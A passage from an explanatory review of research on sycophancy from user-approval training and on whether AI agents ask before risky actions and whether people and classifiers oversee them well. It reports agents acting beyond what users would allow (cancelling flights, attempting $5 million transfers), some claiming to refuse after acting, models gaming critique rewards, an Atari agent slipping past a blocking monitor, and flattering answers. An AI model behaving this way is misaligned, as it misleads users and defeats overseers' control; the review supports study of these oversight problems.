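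Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

λ = (1/β) · ln(average of e^(β·r) over agreeing answers ÷ average of e^(β·r) over corrections)

or zero if this is negative. In the example where agreement always earned one point more, λ is 1, and the model goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that the model had before training. It also requires developers to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably. A model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by mentioning only the facts that support the user. Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but did not train a model with it, though they cite earlier work in which a simpler version reduced sycophancy.

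### How much sycophancy comes from approval?

Approval training isn't the only source of sycophancy, and in some models it seems to be a minor one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models before and after training on preferences. All of the models had already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

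| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Spares the user's feelings in personal advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by a further 11.7 points in a later training stage that used automatically checkable rewards instead of people's preferences.

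*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why studies disagree about where sycophancy comes from. It compares 13 models from five families, including base models, which have only learned to predict text. The base models already shifted toward an answer that the user suggested in the question, especially if the suggestion came from a professor. But they mostly kept their answers when a user later objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training gave in to such objections more often than its base model did. That training included imitating example answers as well as preference training, so training on approval may not be the cause of the increase.

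These results weaken the claim that approval explains most sycophancy in today's models, but they don't contradict the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The models that Yang and colleagues tested learned from curated comparisons, whereas a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learns from people judging their own conversations. Yang and colleagues also point out that larger models wrote many of the example answers. Those models had learned from preferences, so they may have passed on some of the resulting sycophancy.

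In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in preference data, in the instructions given to LLM judges and in the information chatbots have about users. They counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim deserved a challenge.

In three collections of human preferences, the chosen and rejected answers were usually about equally agreeable. The chosen answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the user was often right. The collections differed more on unjustified moral claims. There, Chatbot Arena voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset meant to represent diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This fits the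 suspicion that people are worse judges of answers to their own prompts, but the collections differ in many other ways.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues next trained a small model with LLM judges that followed written criteria for values such as supportiveness. Some of the criteria, which another model had written, rewarded answers that validated the user's views. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Training with judges that favoured these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with judges that favoured their opposites. Twenty random values had no consistent effect.

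The largest effect came from adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, which required no training. This raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding someone else's profile made little difference. A chatbot that remembers its users can therefore become more sycophantic even if nobody trains it on their approval.

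### Are reasons and reactions harder to game?

A written reason can be easier to check than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If a user writes "No, the meeting is on Tuesday", a developer can compare the message with the calendar. If the user only clicks thumbs-down, the developer doesn't know what to check. A flattering answer with the wrong date may still earn a thumbs-up, but the developer can find the error by checking the calendar.

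This advantage disappears if developers turn the reason into a score. Wang and colleagues rewarded models for writing critiques that matched human ones, and the models gamed the reward. When the reward was for covering as many of the human points as possible, a model produced far too many critiques. When they used a stricter measure, it eventually learned to repeat the same critique, so they told the judge to check for repetition.

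Self-distillation from users' replies doesn't reward praise, but it can still teach a model users' mistakes. Suppose a user wrongly insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney. When the model rereads its answer alongside that reply, the probability of "Canberra" might fall from 0.95 to 0.60. The training signal would then be ln(0.60 / 0.95) = −0.46, which would make the correct answer less likely. This is a realistic concern because Yao and colleagues found that most of their trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as uncertain ones when a user named an alternative. If many users share a misconception, the model could learn it.

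The main evidence that training on users' chat remarks improves models doesn't rule out that such training also makes them flatter or manipulate users. Liu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Kleine Buening and colleagues mostly used tests of general answer quality or instruction following, which aren't designed to detect sycophancy.

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model to predict which Reddit comments would do well in votes, then used it to train six chatbots on ordinary conversations. Sycophancy fell in five of the six, though the overall change wasn't statistically significant. But all six did worse on a test of resistance to common misconceptions, while their general knowledge barely changed. Reddit votes come mostly from bystanders, who may care little about flattering the original poster but may still upvote a popular falsehood.

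A system that receives people's reactions as rewards could probably exploit them more easily than considered ratings, because reactions are involuntary and come before people can see the consequences. A camera also records reactions constantly, so the system would get far more evidence about what works on each person. However, an involuntary grimace could reveal that someone dislikes flattery even if they are too polite to complain. The experiments on faces and brain signals didn't test for manipulation, so these points are inferences from how the signals work.

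### Ways to keep the signal

Supporters of learning from users can accept much of this evidence and still argue that developers have been using feedback badly. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help against lies that users eventually discover, such as a false booking, but less against flattery that they never recognise. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week, but people may also return because they have become dependent on it.

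Developers can also combine approval with separate checks. In Han and colleagues' experiment, a weight of 0.1 on hearts increased hearts about a third as much as a weight of 0.3 did. It reduced helpfulness only a quarter as much and caused no repetitive goodbyes. But as long as developers add the rewards together, enough hearts can make up for a less helpful answer. Han and colleagues therefore suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness.

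Some checks don't depend on anyone's opinion. A program that compared a chatbot's claims with the airline's records would catch every false claim about a booking, but it wouldn't catch a chatbot that used the weather to discourage someone from travelling.

Developers can also use feedback as information instead of as a reward. A thumbs-down can prompt an engineer to investigate, and a complaint can become training data once someone has confirmed it is right. Han and colleagues' reward model is also useful as information. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in how many hearts users gave, across ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been trained on hearts. The researchers recommend using it to screen new versions only alongside checks of accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

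Information about a user can still encourage flattery if the chatbot sees it while answering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers summarise user profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for a factual correction.

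## Do systems ask at the right moment, and can people keep answering?

Asking a person before a risky step only helps if the system recognises the risk and the person answers carefully. Researchers have tested both, but mostly in different settings. In the earlier experiments, the systems were still learning by trial and error, so a person's answer also shaped what the system learned. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from already trained language-model agents carrying out tasks, where an answer usually affects only the action in question.

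### Watching a learner explore

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee a learning agent as it played three Atari games. One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something disastrous, the researcher substituted a safe move and the agent received a penalty. A neural network then learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and took over permanently, while the agent continued training at full speed.

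Losing at Atari harms nobody, so the researchers had to decide what would count as a disaster:

| Game | Disaster | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No disasters |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No disasters |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

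Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying Level 1. An early version of the blocking network stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for the Coyote instead. These deaths looked different from those in the network's training data, which is probably why the network didn't block them. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, and the retrained network cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

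Penalties alone didn't make the agents safe. In Pong, an agent that received large penalties for disasters but was never blocked still caused them occasionally, apparently because it forgot the penalties once it had stopped receiving them. The blocking network therefore had to stay in place even after the agent had mastered the game.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time as

time = time per observation × observations per attempted disaster × disasters needed

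In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted disaster × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Attempts were frequent because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. Oversight of this kind takes more human time as the agent gets safer, because there are fewer attempts to collect. After training, the agent attempted a disaster only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent has to explore many rooms before it has met every ledge it could fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

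Saunders and colleagues suggested calling the person only when the agent approaches danger or enters an unfamiliar situation. They added that a rule for when to call must have no false negatives, because nobody is watching if it misses a new kind of disaster.

### Judging imagined behaviour, or asking when stuck

A person can also judge actions that an agent has only simulated. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) first trained a model of how the environment responds to actions, then used it to generate sequences of behaviour. A user labelled each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels before an agent started to act on it.

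The program chose each sequence τ to maximise

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

Here J measures how useful the sequence would be to ask about, p measures how realistic it is, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ at zero, the user might see scenes too strange to judge. The program used four versions of J to search for behaviour whose predicted reward was uncertain, very high or very low, or that was unlike the reward model's training data. Asking about the behaviour with the highest predicted reward can expose specification gaming early. For example, if a reward model wrongly gave a high score to hiding a broken plate, the user could see an imagined robot hide one and object before a real robot did it.

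In a simple navigation task, the finished reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Earlier methods didn't learn to recognise any of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But a program played the user, so the experiment doesn't show how well people judge imagined scenes. The model of the environment was trained on random exploration, which in a real kitchen would include the accidents the method is supposed to prevent. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe expert demonstrations instead, although a model that has seen only safe behaviour might be bad at generating scenes of accidents.

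In Xie and colleagues' experiments, simulated robots asked for help much later, when a network estimated that they were probably already stuck. A helper then reset the scene and identified the point at which recovery had become impossible. Every state after that point is also unrecoverable, so about ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find it in a stretch of 1,000 steps.

On two tasks with objects on a table, the robots needed 80 and 124 resets in about 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. They also needed between 1,000 and 2,100 labels. This is a small burden for a human helper, but the robots request help after they make a mistake.

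None of these experiments tested the arrangement that the theorems about mentors describe, in which a learner consults a real person before a risky step. Saunders and colleagues used real overseers, but the overseers had to watch everything. The other two teams used methods that demand less of people, but tested them only with simulated people.

### Do language-model agents ask before they act?

A language model has read about deleted files and lost money, so it doesn't have to learn of these dangers by trial and error, but it still has to decide when a user would want to be consulted. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. If a user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder", moving a thumbnail to the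 Trash is reasonable because the user can restore it for 30 days. Permanently deleting it can't be undone, so there is more reason to ask first.

Three computer science students gave their own answers, and the table compares the models with the majority:

| Model | Acted when the majority would not | Did not act when the majority would |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
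| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The models differed much more in how often they acted too freely than in how often they held back unnecessarily. Some of the responses counted as errors are reasonable disagreements, since all three students agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

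Agreement with the students is also weak evidence of whether a model responds to the right things. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with them most often, yet raising the stakes did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs of scenarios designed to test this. Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, to show how easily a good score can mislead. The rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but it changed its decision in only 9 of 48 pairs that differed in one important feature.

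Pochampally also gave the ten models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user. All ten asked less often than they had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 40.0% to 6.7%, although these two had the table's lowest rates of acting too freely. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action.

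Explicit rules removed most of the difficulty for the three models that Pochampally tested, which got 97.3–100% of decisions right when a written policy determined the answer. The models seem to have trouble guessing what a user would want, which suggests that users should state the important limits in advance where they can.

#### Knowing when to stop

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents stop when a task has a problem. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records, that makes it wrong to carry out, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses can't get both tasks in a pair right.

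| Model | Failed to act when it should | Failed to hold back when it should | Got both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5% | 34.6% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.5% | 21.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3% | 56.4% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 19.4% | 40.9% | 45.7% |

The two best models had almost the same total score but made very different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 17 models that was better at holding back than at acting.

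Agents were no more careful when a task involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. They held back correctly in 58.5% of these tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money. In 2.6% of the cases where agents should have held back, they carried out the action or delivered the report and then told the user that they had refused.

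Among failures where the problem became apparent during the task, 74% happened after a tool had shown the agent the problem. Better detection of unfamiliar situations wouldn't fix these cases, because the agent already had the information it needed and carried on anyway.

Developers have since released stronger models, but these aren't always better at judging when to stop. Across successive versions, the Claude models got better at holding back by 13 percentage points and the Gemini models by 22. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

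Some developers train models to ask. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, the company puts its model Claude in ambiguous training scenarios and reinforces pausing instead of making an assumption. On the most complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to a summary of the company's usage data in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. But in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

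### When an answer is most useful

Suppose an agent has to prepare a quarterly report and spends 30 actions on a table of calendar quarters before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. A question at the second step would have saved most of that work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express the loss as an upper limit on the value of an answer at time t:

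value(t) ≤ value(0) · (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. If 60% of them did, an answer is worth at most 40% of what it would have been worth at the start.

To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues removed a piece of information from 84 task descriptions and supplied it at a fixed point in the work. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on two sets of tasks. The missing information was the user's goal or an input, such as which data to use.

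| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

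On the short tasks, learning the goal helped a great deal at the start and almost not at all by the middle. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer, but even very late answers helped in their code-repair tests. The clearest case of apparent harm, from input supplied 90% of the way through a short task, amounts to about two cases in 28. Late answers are usually less useful, but the evidence that they do harm is weak.

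In a separate test on office tasks, three models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer sessions (3% versus 11%), though the two models may differ in many other ways.

These experiments measure whether the agent finished the job, not whether it caused harm. For an irreversible action, the deadline for asking is just before the agent takes it, however much of the task remains.

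### Sharing one person's attention

People increasingly run several agents at once, and the agents' questions compete for attention. One coding agent might need to know which time zone defines a business day while another needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out how to divide one person's attention among the agents. In each period, an agent can search for the answer itself, continue with other parts of its task or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

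An agent with no other work left, whose question is already waiting, should keep searching while the person is away as long as

q · (η + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the penalty for taking the person's time to answer, w is the penalty for each period of delay, a is the chance that the person is available in any period, and c is the penalty for a search. A successful search saves the person's time and an average wait of 1/a periods. If η and w are both 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, a search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 3.3%.

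An agent that still has other work may do best to ask sooner than an idle one, because the answer can arrive while it works. So developers shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask. They also can't rank questions by fixed priority, because an urgent question may belong second if the agent is likely to find the answer itself and only the person can answer the others.

Wang and colleagues propose a policy that saves time by estimating how much each pair of tasks would delay the other. Across 864 synthetic cases, it did 18–31% better on average than three standard rules for when to ask, and came within 0.07% of the best possible result. But they assume that every answer is correct, however many questions the person has already answered, so the policy doesn't protect against careless answers.

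### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurement of how carefully people answer. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

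Real users might be more careful than the testers, who worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. The testers who had seen 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was defending a decision to replace these prompts with an automatic check. Even so, real users could do three times better than 13.6% and still miss most dangerous commands.

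In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that people are careless, since most commands are probably harmless. But only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. A developer who studied only the approvals might mistake declining care for growing trust.

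Some prompts also give people little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of how agents handle files, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

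Users who are tired of prompts often create a standing rule that lets some commands run without one. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written such a rule. Many of these rules cover anything that runs through Python, which in practice allows almost any action. A user who approves one harmless script with such a rule also approves every future Python script.

#### Fewer questions, or a different kind

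People seem to pay more attention to questions about a whole plan than to requests for permission to take a single step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people are reading the plans. One question about a plan could replace dozens about its steps, as long as the agent then follows the plan.

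*Options, Not Clicks* tested Conleash, a system that enforces limits users state once, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else. Users with Conleash were 3.5 times as likely to grant permission for a limited range of actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could undo the action, which would help people save their attention for the few prompts that matter.

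Anthropic's solution is a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, which checks most of the commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline over a session. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. If those testers are typical, routine human approval adds almost nothing to a check this good. The classifier still missed about one dangerous command in nine, so if ten came up and its mistakes were independent, it would stop all ten only about 31% of the time.

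### How far practice is from the theorems

The theorems about mentors assume a learner that recognises every situation in which it should ask, and a mentor whose answers are almost always safe and stay that way. Language-model agents don't yet meet the first requirement. They acted anyway in 20–59% of the DelegationBench cases where the majority favoured holding back, while Saunders and colleagues' standard was no false negatives at all. Written rules bring some models close to that standard, but only for dangers that somebody has foreseen.

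People who approve commands fall even further short of what the mentor is required to do. In the antique table example, asking was worthwhile only if the owner approved fewer than 17% of harmful plans, but Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. The number of questions makes this worse. Even when a single number describes each situation, the bound for Plaut and colleagues' algorithm allows about 1,000 questions in the first 10,000 steps, while the testers were catching very little after 50.

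The comparison is somewhat unfair, because in most of the theorems the learner asks "What would you do?" and not "May I do this?" People can't answer the first question by clicking "Always Allow", so it might hold their attention better, although each answer takes more work. The studies of approval fatigue didn't test that kind of question.

A classifier comes closer than a person to being a mentor that never tires, and Cohen and colleagues allow the mentor to be a trusted AI system. But a classifier that misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands would be a poor choice where a single mistake is irreversible.

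There is much less evidence about human attention when learners are still exploring. The Atari overseers were researchers who had designed the experiment, knew exactly what to look for and worked for only a few hours. They still mislabelled enough frames that 20 minutes of corrections, followed by retraining, removed 95% of the remaining deaths.
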